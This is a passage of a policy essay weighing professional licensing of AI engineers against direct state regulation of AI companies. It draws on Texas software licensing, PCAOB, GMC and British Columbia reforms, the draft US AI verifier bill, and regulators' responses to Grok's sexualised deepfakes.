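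Choi's test grants an occupation the customary care standard when its science is too uncertain to replace personal judgement, when even competent work sometimes ends badly, and when society needs the service regardless. Medicine passes easily, and Choi thinks ordinary software development passes too, but he calls AI "a closer question".

He thinks AI could become more orderly than ordinary software. Programmers build conventional software line by line, in many different ways. AI developers mostly choose from a small set of model designs that have worked before, gather data, and let the training process produce the model. They can also measure errors more easily. If experts come to agree on how to do this well, a jury can decide whether a developer took reasonable care without deferring to the profession. For now, developers still settle many of their choices by trial and error, which is a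 reason to treat them as professionals.

Choi also questions whether society needs AI services. He compares AI to early aviation. In 1938 an influential summary of American tort law classed flying as "ultrahazardous", partly because it was not yet a common or essential way to travel. Aircraft operators therefore had to pay for the harm from crashes however careful they had been. Choi would apply the same rule, called strict liability, to AI for now, and a Jotwell reviewer of his article agrees. This part of his argument is already weaker, because AI is now an ordinary part of many people's work. But a companion chatbot is still not essential as emergency surgery is, so the answer may differ from product to product.

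Sharma replies to Choi that a lack of agreed standards is a reason to create a profession, because licensing forces a field to mature. That is a fair answer to people who think AI has no standards, but it misses Choi's argument. Choi thinks disagreement among experts is a reason to treat AI engineers as professionals, and expects the case for doing so to weaken as experts reach agreement.

Sharma and Choi also disagree about whether a licence is necessary. Sharma says that without a licensing system, courts will refuse to apply customary care to AI engineers. Choi says licences, degrees and ethical codes are neither necessary nor sufficient, and points out that courts first applied malpractice law to doctors and lawyers when both professions were poorly organised and not much respected. If Choi is right, courts could already treat AI engineers as professionals, and a licence would add the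 tribunal and the power to stop someone working.

The standards are patchy. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that the US government's risk management framework for AI describes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". If experts cannot agree on how to measure whether a model is safe or fair, a tribunal will struggle to find that an engineer measured it badly.

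However, experts can agree on what counts as bad work. Sharma cites a review of 62 AI models that used chest scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The review found none of them fit for clinical use. Other reviewers of the COVID tools found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested them. They could recognise these mistakes without a complete theory of good medical AI. Choi suggests compiling a list of the worst practices in AI development, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

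A tribunal could discipline engineers using a list of things no competent engineer would do, since that is mostly what it needs to know. The list could reasonably include releasing a companion chatbot with half its self-harm tests unfinished. But nobody can yet honestly certify that an engineer who passes an exam will build safe systems. The ACM objected to licensing software engineers partly for that reason more than 25 years ago.

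### What happened when Texas licensed software engineers

In June 1998, the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it could issue licences, partly because Texas law reserved the word "engineer" for licence holders. John Speed explained in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that the board feared the restriction would become a hardship for the many people who already called themselves software engineers. According to Thompson, the licence allowed holders to use the title, sell engineering consultancy and work on public projects.

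Texas asked ACM and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to help with the exam. ACM's Council voted against licensing in May 1999, calling it "premature", and in June 2000 it withdrew from the two societies' joint committee. Its reasons appeared in *Communications of the ACM*. The only legal route to a licence was to become a professional engineer, which meant passing exams in subjects that most programmers never use, such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The Council also thought the public would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and that nobody knew enough to give such an assurance.

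ACM's advisers were divided. Some panel members hoped licensing would help the field mature, which is essentially Sharma's argument. *Communications of the ACM* reported that the majority feared ACM's involvement would look like an endorsement and falsely convince people that the field already knew how to keep them safe. Cem Kaner, a software engineering professor and lawyer who sat on one of the study panels, wrote in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"* that licensing was likely to seriously harm the profession.

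Four years after Texas began licensing software engineers, two Rice University professors who had opposed the licence concluded that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". They wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that no student had asked them about it. The clearest change they could find at Rice was that the university had renamed its software engineering course "software construction".

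The licence's supporters tried again at national level. In 2008, NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies formed a group to promote a software engineering exam. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, 2012) describes how the exam was developed. A task force listed what a software engineer should know, and the researchers sent a survey to 4,386 working email addresses and received 323 completed replies. Respondents rated 44 of the 48 areas of knowledge as important. The planned exam had 80 questions, 12 of them on safety, security and privacy. Laplante and colleagues expected ten states to require licences for some software engineers once the exam was ready in 2013, and all states to do so eventually.

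Few people took the US licensing exam for software engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which owned the exam, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings, or about 16 per sitting. In April 2018, 19 people registered. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. It last offered the software exam in April 2019.

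IEEE-USA InSight attributed the low number of software engineers seeking licences to a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, which covered material many good software engineers had not studied. But the main reason was probably that few of them needed a licence. Texas created its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at a school killed nearly 300 students and teachers, and the first law was strict. In 1965 the legislature exempted employees of private industry, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. Other states have similar exemptions, and most software engineers work for companies.

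This history counts mainly against optional AI licences, though it is often a reason for pessimism about AI licences in general. The examiners found enough to ask about, and the exam failed because people could do the same jobs without it. Sharma's licence would be compulsory for anyone building commercial AI, so engineers would have to take whatever exam the board set. A separate AI board would issue it and could leave thermodynamics out of the exam. NSPE's position is more likely to run into the old problems because it takes the professional engineer's licence as its standard. NSPE helped develop the failed exam, according to its *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

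The Rice professors made another objection, which would still apply if the law changed. They argued that licences protect customers who cannot tell a competent engineer from a fraud, but that companies hire most software developers and can tell the difference. This is true of companies, but the user of a companion chatbot did not choose the engineer and cannot inspect the work. Sharma compares such users to people crossing a bridge, who are injured if it collapses even though a city commissioned it.

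### How far AI work resembles medicine

Sharma draws heavily on medicine, as did *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021), which proposed medical codes as a template for AI on the grounds that both fields have an enormous effect on society. That similarity does not mean the same kind of rules will work. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, names four ways in which AI development differs from medicine.

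Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their main duty is to an employer whose interests may conflict with the public's. Medicine has worked out over a long history, often after terrible failures, what a good doctor does, but AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such tradition. Medicine also has tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and case reviews, while AI developers have to work out for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires. AI also lacks medicine's legal and professional means of holding people to account.

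Mittelstadt was criticising the dozens of ethical declarations that companies and governments had issued by 2019, not licences, and part of his argument supports licensing. A licensing system would directly supply the missing means of accountability, and it could develop practical rules and a professional tradition over time. Sharma points out that American medicine was dreadful in the mid-1800s, when perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write and surgeons kept using instruments they had dropped. Doctors built the profession that people now admire, partly through licensing.

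The lack of a clear equivalent to a doctor's patient is harder to deal with, and the difficulty depends on the product. A companion chatbot has one user at a time, whose safety is an obvious priority. A system that scores loan applications serves a bank but affects applicants, whose interests conflict with the bank's and with one another's. A general-purpose model has users who want incompatible things. "Do no harm" gives an engineer little guidance when any setting will hurt somebody.

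Like AI engineers, civil engineers have no patients, but they owe a duty to the public whoever is paying them. They can apply that duty because most people agree that a bridge should stay up. An AI licence would work best where the harm is equally clear, such as a suicide or a car crash. A tribunal would find it much harder to judge political bias.

Mittelstadt also doubts that anyone can trace a harmful result to one member of a large team, and says developers may never learn what their choices led to. A seal partly solves the tracing problem because it settles in advance who is responsible. That may be hard on the person who signs, particularly if the company picks someone junior. The board could require the signatory to have the authority to stop a release.

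### Who would control the board

Licensing keeps people out of a profession, which raises prices and benefits those already in it. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed professions, and some of the requirements are hard to defend. Sharma quotes a finding that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians.

She takes the problem seriously and separates it into lax standards, weak enforcement and needless barriers to entry. Doctors' groups have been guilty of all three at various times, and state medical boards have too little money and staff to watch doctors properly. She proposes a well-funded federal board that includes lay members and as many non-practising engineers as practising ones. A separate agency such as the FTC could enforce the standards, and antitrust law could restrain the board if it abused its power.

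Sharma also argues that licensing individuals would benefit the biggest companies less than licensing companies or models would. Engineers who left a large company would keep their licences and could show them to investors when starting a new one. This seems right, although an engineer from a leading lab can already impress investors with the lab's name. But the cost of licensing would fall mainly on small firms. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford a few licences, while a three-person start-up might have to hire a licensed engineer just to sign off on its work.

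A more serious difficulty is that Sharma's case against government regulation also applies to the federal board of AI engineers she proposes. She says that the state cannot afford AI experts and that industry captures the agencies that depend on its advice. Her board would need the same experts. Most of them work for, used to work for, or hope to work for a handful of companies, and the guidelines they wrote would determine how fast those companies could release products. Non-practising engineers would help, but lay members would often have to take the technical advice on trust.

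Choi also wonders why the public should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its leaders do not think it can. Many of the field's most prominent figures have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and some have asked for a pause.

### Engineers abroad and code written by AI

If an American licence slowed development, a company could move its engineers to another country. Mittelstadt notes that AI teams are often already multinational. The best defence would be to tie the rule to where the product is sold, so that any chatbot on sale in the United States would need a licensed engineer's approval, wherever its makers lived. American engineering licences already work somewhat like this, since engineers generally need one in each state where they practise.

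That would cover companies that want American customers, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download from a foreign website, because no company has to ask permission to sell it. A board would also find it hard to investigate an engineer in a country that did not cooperate. The single federal licence that Sharma prefers would avoid differences between states but would not solve these problems.

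AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the engineer responsible for a product may have written very little of it and read only part of the rest. If a licence applied to whoever wrote the code, there would often be nobody to discipline.

Writing code was never the most important part of building an AI model. According to Choi, developers use mostly ready-made software and contribute by choosing the design, data and tests. Texas law lets a firm offer engineering services when people without licences do the work, provided a licensed engineer supervises them directly. A licensing board could treat an AI coding agent much like an unlicensed assistant.

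A licensed engineer can check a junior colleague's drawings, but nobody can read code as fast as AI produces it. Requiring engineers to read everything would cancel much of the benefit of using AI, but without any specific requirement their signatures would become a formality. The guidelines would have to say what the person who signs must check personally. For the companion chatbot, that might mean the complete results of the self-harm tests and a sample of conversations, including some that she chose herself. She could do that in a day or two without reading any code. Her review would be less convincing if AI had also written and graded the tests, so somebody would need to check the tests and the grading too.

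### British proposals for a register

In Britain the main advocate of licensing is BCS, formerly the British Computer Society. FutureScot reported that it has asked for a licence for people in "high-stakes" AI roles, to reduce the risk of an AI version of the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local post offices. About 19% of IT professionals in a BCS survey had faced an ethical challenge at work in 2023. BCS also wanted safe channels for whistleblowers, and wanted chief executives who make decisions about AI to share the responsibility. Including executives is a useful addition to Sharma's focus on engineers, because the manager who pushes for a quick release may not be an engineer.

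BCS can remove a member from its register, but it said in UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* that "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them". It asked the next government to turn chartered status, its senior professional qualification, into a licence to practise in fields such as AI. The BCS register currently lists only members who have chosen to appear on it.

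Its 2025 proposal was more modest. *Public want higher professional standards for government IT staff* (Markson, 2025) reported on a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults, commissioned by BCS, in which 85% said that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a public register and follow an independent code. Half thought that an independent body such as BCS should uphold the standards, according to the Engineering Council, which oversees Britain's engineering profession. BCS would gain members and influence from such a rule, and people tend to favour safeguards when they aren't asked to pay for them, so the 85% probably overstates support for a real scheme.

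BCS then recommended making registration a condition of every technology job in the public sector. The government could do this as an employer, without creating a licensing board for the whole industry. However, the rule would not apply to a private company that sells companion chatbots to the public. To affect AI companies, the government would also have to buy systems only from suppliers whose responsible engineers were registered.

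## Should the state regulate companies instead

Even a compulsory register of engineers would leave the decision to release a chatbot with the company that sells it. Some people conclude that the state should regulate the company directly rather than regulate membership of a profession.

The manager who wanted the companion chatbot out by Friday was reacting to a competitor, and a different manager would have felt the same pressure. The company collects the revenue, holds the test results and can switch off the product. A regulator could demand the test results, fine the company more than it gained by launching early, or keep the chatbot off the market. It could do any of this without working out which of two hundred employees was to blame.

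How much danger the public should accept in return for useful AI is a political question, and engineers have no special right to settle it. Voters cannot remove a professional society's ethics committee as they can a government that gets it wrong.

Professions would still have plenty to do under this arrangement. Their members would draft technical standards, work for the firms that audit AI companies, and testify in court about whether a company's tests were good enough.

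Auditors, doctors and engineers each lost some of their power to govern themselves after a disaster. The results are a rough guide to what regulators could achieve with AI.

### American auditors after Enron

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, although the company pays for the audit. Until 2002, American accountants wrote their own auditing standards and the big firms reviewed one another's work. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms, audited the energy trader Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in off-the-books partnerships. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other services, so Andersen had good reason to keep its client happy. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the investigation approached. At around the same time, Deloitte finished a review of Andersen's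 quality controls and approved them.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. Its stated purpose is to protect investors by overseeing the audits of public companies (PCAOB, 2025). The board writes the auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine firms or bar individuals from auditing listed companies. Only two of its five members may be accountants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, appoints the members and approves the budget. The reform left the state boards in place, and they still license accountants.

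Some of the best evidence that inspections work comes from abroad. Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The comparison is fairly good because both groups had to follow the same standards and only one could expect an inspection. However, the study does not show that inspections prevent accounting scandals as large as Enron.

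American audits are still far from perfect. The board found that 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors pick risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member pointed out that deficiency rates had fallen for two years running, and asked whether the board therefore needed less money. But if inspections caused the improvement, cutting them could reverse it.

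In 2025, House Republicans tried to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and give its work to the SEC, but the final budget law left out the provision. That December, under pressure from the SEC, the board cut its own budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and its chair's salary by 52%, according to *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called the move a check on the board's "considerable authority", according to *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (CFO Brew, 2026).

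In April 2026 the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to find the clients and accounts that need the most scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported that this could allow more inspections. Relying on the firms' assessments would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look.

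### British doctors after Shipman

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 250 of his patients, mostly by injecting them with diamorphine. In 1976, a court had convicted him of forging prescriptions to feed his addiction to pethidine, another opioid. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising.

Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in *Safeguarding Patients* (2004) that the GMC had been too concerned with the interests of doctors. Doctors elected 19 of its 35 members, and Smith thought elected members were likely to feel answerable to their voters.

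The government ended the elections, and since 2009 the GMC's council has consisted of appointed members, half of them lay people. In 2008 the GMC replaced proof beyond reasonable doubt with the ordinary civil standard in disciplinary cases. Since 2012 a tribunal service within the GMC, but with its own management, has heard serious cases. Since December 2012 doctors have also had to show every five years that they are fit to practise, through a process called revalidation that relies mainly on annual appraisals at work.

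Doctors still pay for the GMC, help to write its guidance and sit on its tribunals. Keith Pearson reviewed revalidation for the GMC in 2017 and found that it had made regular appraisals more common. It is much harder to tell whether patients are safer, partly because hospitals changed in many other ways over the same period.

Revalidation might well have missed Shipman, who was popular with his patients. He avoided detection largely because he could certify the deaths of people he had killed. Smith recommended independent scrutiny of deaths in 2003, but England and Wales did not require a medical examiner or a coroner to look at every death until September 2024. That reform applies to every doctor and does not depend on a complaint. A rule requiring an outsider to see a chatbot's test results before it goes on sale would work similarly.

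### Engineers in British Columbia

In August 2014 a dam at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia gave way, releasing about 25 million cubic metres of water and mine waste into nearby lakes and streams. Some of the engineers later faced discipline. For more than a decade, the province had relied on professionals hired by companies to judge whether projects met environmental rules, an approach known as professional reliance.

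The lawyer Mark Haddock reviewed the approach for the provincial government and made 121 recommendations in 2018. That November, the legislature passed the Professional Governance Act, most of which took effect in February 2021. It put the bodies that license engineers, foresters, biologists and some other professionals under a government superintendent, who can investigate the bodies' performance and issue directives to them. The bodies must serve the public and may not lobby for their members. Members of the engineers' body still elect most of its board, and engineers still license and discipline one another.

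Engineering firms now need permits too, which is the most relevant change for AI. A firm must have a written plan for keeping its work up to standard and must name licensed engineers who take responsibility for that work. If a firm pushes its engineers to cut corners, the regulator can therefore act against the firm as well as the engineers.

There is still little evidence on whether the law has improved safety, and large dams fail so rarely that this may not change for decades. Companies also still hire the engineers whose reports officials rely on.

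Quebec's government took more drastic action, putting the province's order of engineers under trusteeship from 2016 to 2019. A public inquiry had exposed collusion and corruption in construction contracts, in which engineering firms had taken part. The order kept its power to license engineers throughout.

### How much the state took over

In all these cases the government took over supervision but left most of the technical work to the profession. Former auditors inspect audits, doctors help to judge doctors, and engineers decide what counts as a sound dam. The self-regulators also had warnings beforehand. The SEC had fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management six months before Enron collapsed, and the GMC knew about Shipman's forged prescriptions.

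The reforms differ mainly in what the regulator looks at. PCAOB inspectors examine the files of particular audits whether or not anybody has complained. The GMC mostly waits for complaints about individual doctors and leaves routine checks to their employers. British Columbia's engineering regulator does some of both, since it can also check on firms.

The American approach looks like the best fit for AI companies, which release so many products and updates that a regulator relying on complaints would act only after people had been injured. But the PCAOB had an established auditing profession to inspect. Hardly anyone has spent a career auditing AI models, so a legislature would have to create an auditing profession and its supervisor at the same time.

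### Can regulators do without the professions

Defenders of self-regulation say that governments lack expertise, that industry will capture the regulators, and that regulators end up relying on professionals anyway.

The PCAOB shows that a public body can hire experts if it pays them well. Its chair used to earn $672,676 a year, and high salaries were partly meant to attract people from private accounting firms. Pay has since been cut, and salaries at an AI regulator would be even more vulnerable to cuts because the market rate is so much higher.

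The PCAOB has also had trouble with capture. Some of its staff left for KPMG, one of the firms it inspects, and KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The leak embarrassed the board, but under the previous system the firms reviewed one another, with no outside inspectors. Restricting former regulators' employment at regulated firms is a better response to capture than letting the firms regulate themselves.

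Regulators rely on professionals' expertise. A tribunal needs a surgeon to explain whether an operation was competent, but that does not mean surgeons should choose the tribunal. Similarly, a court could ask an AI engineer whether a set of self-harm tests was adequate without giving AI engineers control of the law on chatbots.

A better argument for keeping some professional discipline is that governments change their minds. The PCAOB, for example, raised its budget and then cut it within about a year. An academy or professional society can keep a rule in force after a government loses interest, though so far these bodies have been less keen than governments to act against AI companies.

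### Licensed verifiers for AI companies

Some recent proposals combine a public regulator with private experts. In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes a system of "independent verification organizations", essentially licensed auditors for AI companies.

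Developers with revenue above $500 million that build the most advanced models would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether to deploy a model. They would also have to hire a licensed verifier to check whether the plan is good enough and whether they follow it. The verifier would get access to company materials and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Audits would take place twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

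CAISI would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence for breaking the rules, using obsolete methods, or seriously failing to stay independent. This is a kind of professional discipline, but it applies to the people who check the AI rather than those who build it.

Andersen's failure at Enron points to two weaknesses in the draft. The developer would choose and hire its own verifier, just as Enron chose Andersen. The verifiers would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. There is a sensible reason for this, since few firms would take the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But the fear of lawsuits helps keep auditors careful, and even that was not enough at Andersen. Without it, the quality of the audits would depend almost entirely on CAISI checking the verifiers' work and being willing to revoke licences.

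CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from developers and verifiers, and could pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Even after its cuts, the PCAOB has more than three times that amount, and it oversees a profession whose methods are far more settled. CAISI could make the verifiers more independent by assigning them to developers and paying them out of the fees.

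The draft is also narrow. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that most companies that only use AI would have no new duties. Sexualised images and dangerous advice to a lonely user would probably not count as catastrophic risks, so the companion chatbot could still be released on Friday. The draft would protect an employee who reported a violation of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay, but the engineer with the unfinished tests would first have to identify a law her company had broken.

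The House draft bill to regulate AI may never become law. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. The House Democrats' commission on AI thought the draft fell well short of what was needed. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers doubted it would even get out of committee.

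Britain has instead started with the people who would do the checking. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out plans for a profession of AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether AI systems do what their makers claim. The government would bring together experts and interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assessor needs, and later perhaps set up professional certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

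The government preferred to begin by certifying people, because it thought there were too few agreed standards to certify the methods themselves yet. That is reasonable, but the plan does not require any AI company to hire an assessor. American software engineers mostly ignored a licence they did not need for their jobs, and AI companies could also ignore certified assessors. The US draft would at least guarantee the verifiers some customers.

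### Executives who have to sign

Fining a company may not affect the executive who made the decision, especially if shareholders pay the fine and the executive has left. Several proposals would therefore make a named executive accountable for the company's AI.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and a wilfully false certificate can mean up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have found the rule hard to use. The first chief executive they tried under it, Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 despite a huge accounting fraud there. The rule has probably had more effect by changing what executives ask their staff before they sign than through prosecutions.

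California nearly adopted a version for AI. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to submit a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Legislators removed the bill's perjury penalty for false statements before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

British banks have had a broader system since 2016. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. They fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He kept his job for another three years. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the financial regulator to explain which managers are accountable when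 a bank's use of AI harms customers.

Nobody has yet applied the system used in banking to the companies that build AI, but it would be easy to adapt. Before the companion chatbot went on sale, the company would have to tell a regulator which executive was responsible for safety testing. That executive would have to show that she had read the results and had a reason for going ahead. A manager could no longer quietly ask a different engineer to approve the release, because the same executive would still be responsible.

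Naming a responsible executive also does not require a licensed profession. A licensing board can revoke only the licences of its members, while a regulator with powers like those in banking could bar anyone from running an AI company, whatever their training. As with an engineer's seal, a company might choose someone too junior to delay a launch. Banking regulators reduce that risk by approving senior managers before they start, and an AI regulator would probably have to do the same.

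### What regulators did about Grok

Many governments could respond to Grok's sexualised images without first creating an AI profession, because they already had laws on illegal content and privacy. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes lawsuits that cite a campaign group's estimate that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in under two weeks, including 23,000 that showed children.

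Existing rules had failed to prevent it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had produced three such reports, none of which mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Companies that assess themselves can leave out risks unless somebody checks, which is a good argument for outside verifiers.

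Governments moved quickly once the images had spread. The table shows some steps they took in the first seven weeks, as listed in Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Told X to take down obscene images and report back within 72 hours |
| 7 January | Australia's online safety regulator | Announced an investigation, but said the child-related examples it had seen did not meet the legal definition of abuse material |
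| 14 January | California's governor and attorney general | Demanded answers from xAI |
| 20 January | Brazil's government and prosecutors | Gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok spreading fake sexualised content |
| 21 January | The Philippines | Said it would lift its block on Grok after the developer promised to remove image-manipulation tools |
| 23 January | Malaysia | Said it had restored access after X added safeguards |
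| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Raided X's office and ordered Musk to face questions in April |
| 17 February | Ireland's data protection regulator | Opened an investigation into Grok's handling of personal data |

On 14 January xAI restricted image editing for all users and began to block pictures of people in revealing clothing in places where such images were illegal. It is impossible to say how much regulators contributed to this, since the company was also getting terrible publicity. But the Philippines and Malaysia both got concessions in return for lifting their blocks, so the threat of losing a market very likely had some effect. In India, which got less, X blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts, but officials reportedly found this insufficient, according to Tech Policy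 Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*.

The new safeguards did not work well. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online abuse, decided that regulators were too slow and went to court itself. X and xAI told the Amsterdam District Court that they had installed filters, but Offlimits produced screenshots showing that Grok could still make sexualised images from a photo of a real person.

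On 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the companies to stop Grok from digitally undressing Dutch residents without their consent, and barred X from offering Grok while it could still make illegal images. The penalty was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

Offlimits had filed the case only in February. The judges did not need to understand how an image model works, because the companies had to show that their safeguards worked, and they could not. The argument that outsiders lack expertise is not very convincing for harms that anyone can see in a screenshot.

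Even so, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had told investors that Grok's legal risks exceeded €460 million, an amount that makes the Dutch maximum small by comparison.

The big regulatory investigations have been much slower. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It opened its case against X on 12 January, and *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) shows that the case was still open in October, without even a provisional finding. X had fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography after Ofcom raised it, but that fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then narrowed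 the case to X's duties on illegal content so that it could move faster. The European Commission's case was also undecided in early December, when Vergnolle noted that the US administration was putting heavy pressure on European regulators to enforce the law less.

A regulator that fines a company may not be able to collect the money. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 companies under the Online Safety Act, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two companies had paid, for a total of £135,000. Most of the companies were small and based abroad, and Griffiths expected larger ones to pay more readily because they tend to have assets in Britain. Griffiths also suggested that Parliament let Ofcom order a company to act in urgent cases while an investigation continues. Ofcom might have used that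 power to deal with Grok in January.

Legislators produced new rules within a year. Since 1 August, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexual images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued to block the law, with support from the US Justice Department. Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law, calling it a response to "undisputed harm".

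The EU's ban on such systems took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) notes that companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but there is reason to expect slow enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper system for enforcing the ban.

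Regulators have been slow, but they have done more than the Royal Society, and a court case could also help the Society establish what Musk himself decided. Virginia filed a lawsuit on 23 November, alongside a similar one from Oregon, alleging that Musk led a decision to remove safeguards and promote sexual content to win users for Grok. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the company blames users who "deliberately" broke its terms and got round its safeguards. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide who is right.

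## Which AI developers and executives these bodies can reach

The Dutch court could give orders to X and xAI because they offered Grok in the Netherlands. Academies and professional societies have power only over their members, and most people who build AI probably don't belong to one.

### Few developers join a professional society

ACM had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year, according to *New role*, a post by its incoming Secretary/Treasurer (Crick, 2026). Compare the Cloud's *ACM Names Alison Derbenwick Miller as CEO* (2026) gives a round figure of 110,000. IEEE's president wrote in December 2025 that its membership had passed 500,000 for the first time (IEEE, 2025). IEEE now reports over 533,000 members, but they include people who design power grids and radio antennas. BCS had 69,691 members in August 2025, about 1,100 fewer than a year before, according to its *Annual Report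 and Consolidated Financial Statements*. Of those members, 13,447 were students.

Estimates of the number of software developers vary a lot. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) puts the world total at 48.4 million, including amateurs. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* (2025) reports that SlashData counted 36.5 million professionals at the start of 2025. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* puts the number of professionals at 20.8 million.

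The three societies would cover only about 3.4% of professional developers even if the lowest estimate of the number of developers were right, every member were a professional developer, and nobody belonged to two of the societies. The true share must be lower, because the societies also have many members who are students, academics and electrical engineers. Even at 3.4%, a team of 200 people working on a chatbot would include about seven members, who might have had nothing to do with approving its release.

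BCS reaches a somewhat larger share of the workforce in its home country, the UK. Its non-student members, some of whom live abroad, equal at most about 5.6% of the well over a million people it says work directly in information technology there. Employers don't seem to be pushing staff to join. According to the minutes of a BCS branch meeting in November 2025, corporate sign-ups were slow because people do not always see the value of membership (BCS (2025)). IEEE accepts only individuals as members, so it could not expel OpenAI.

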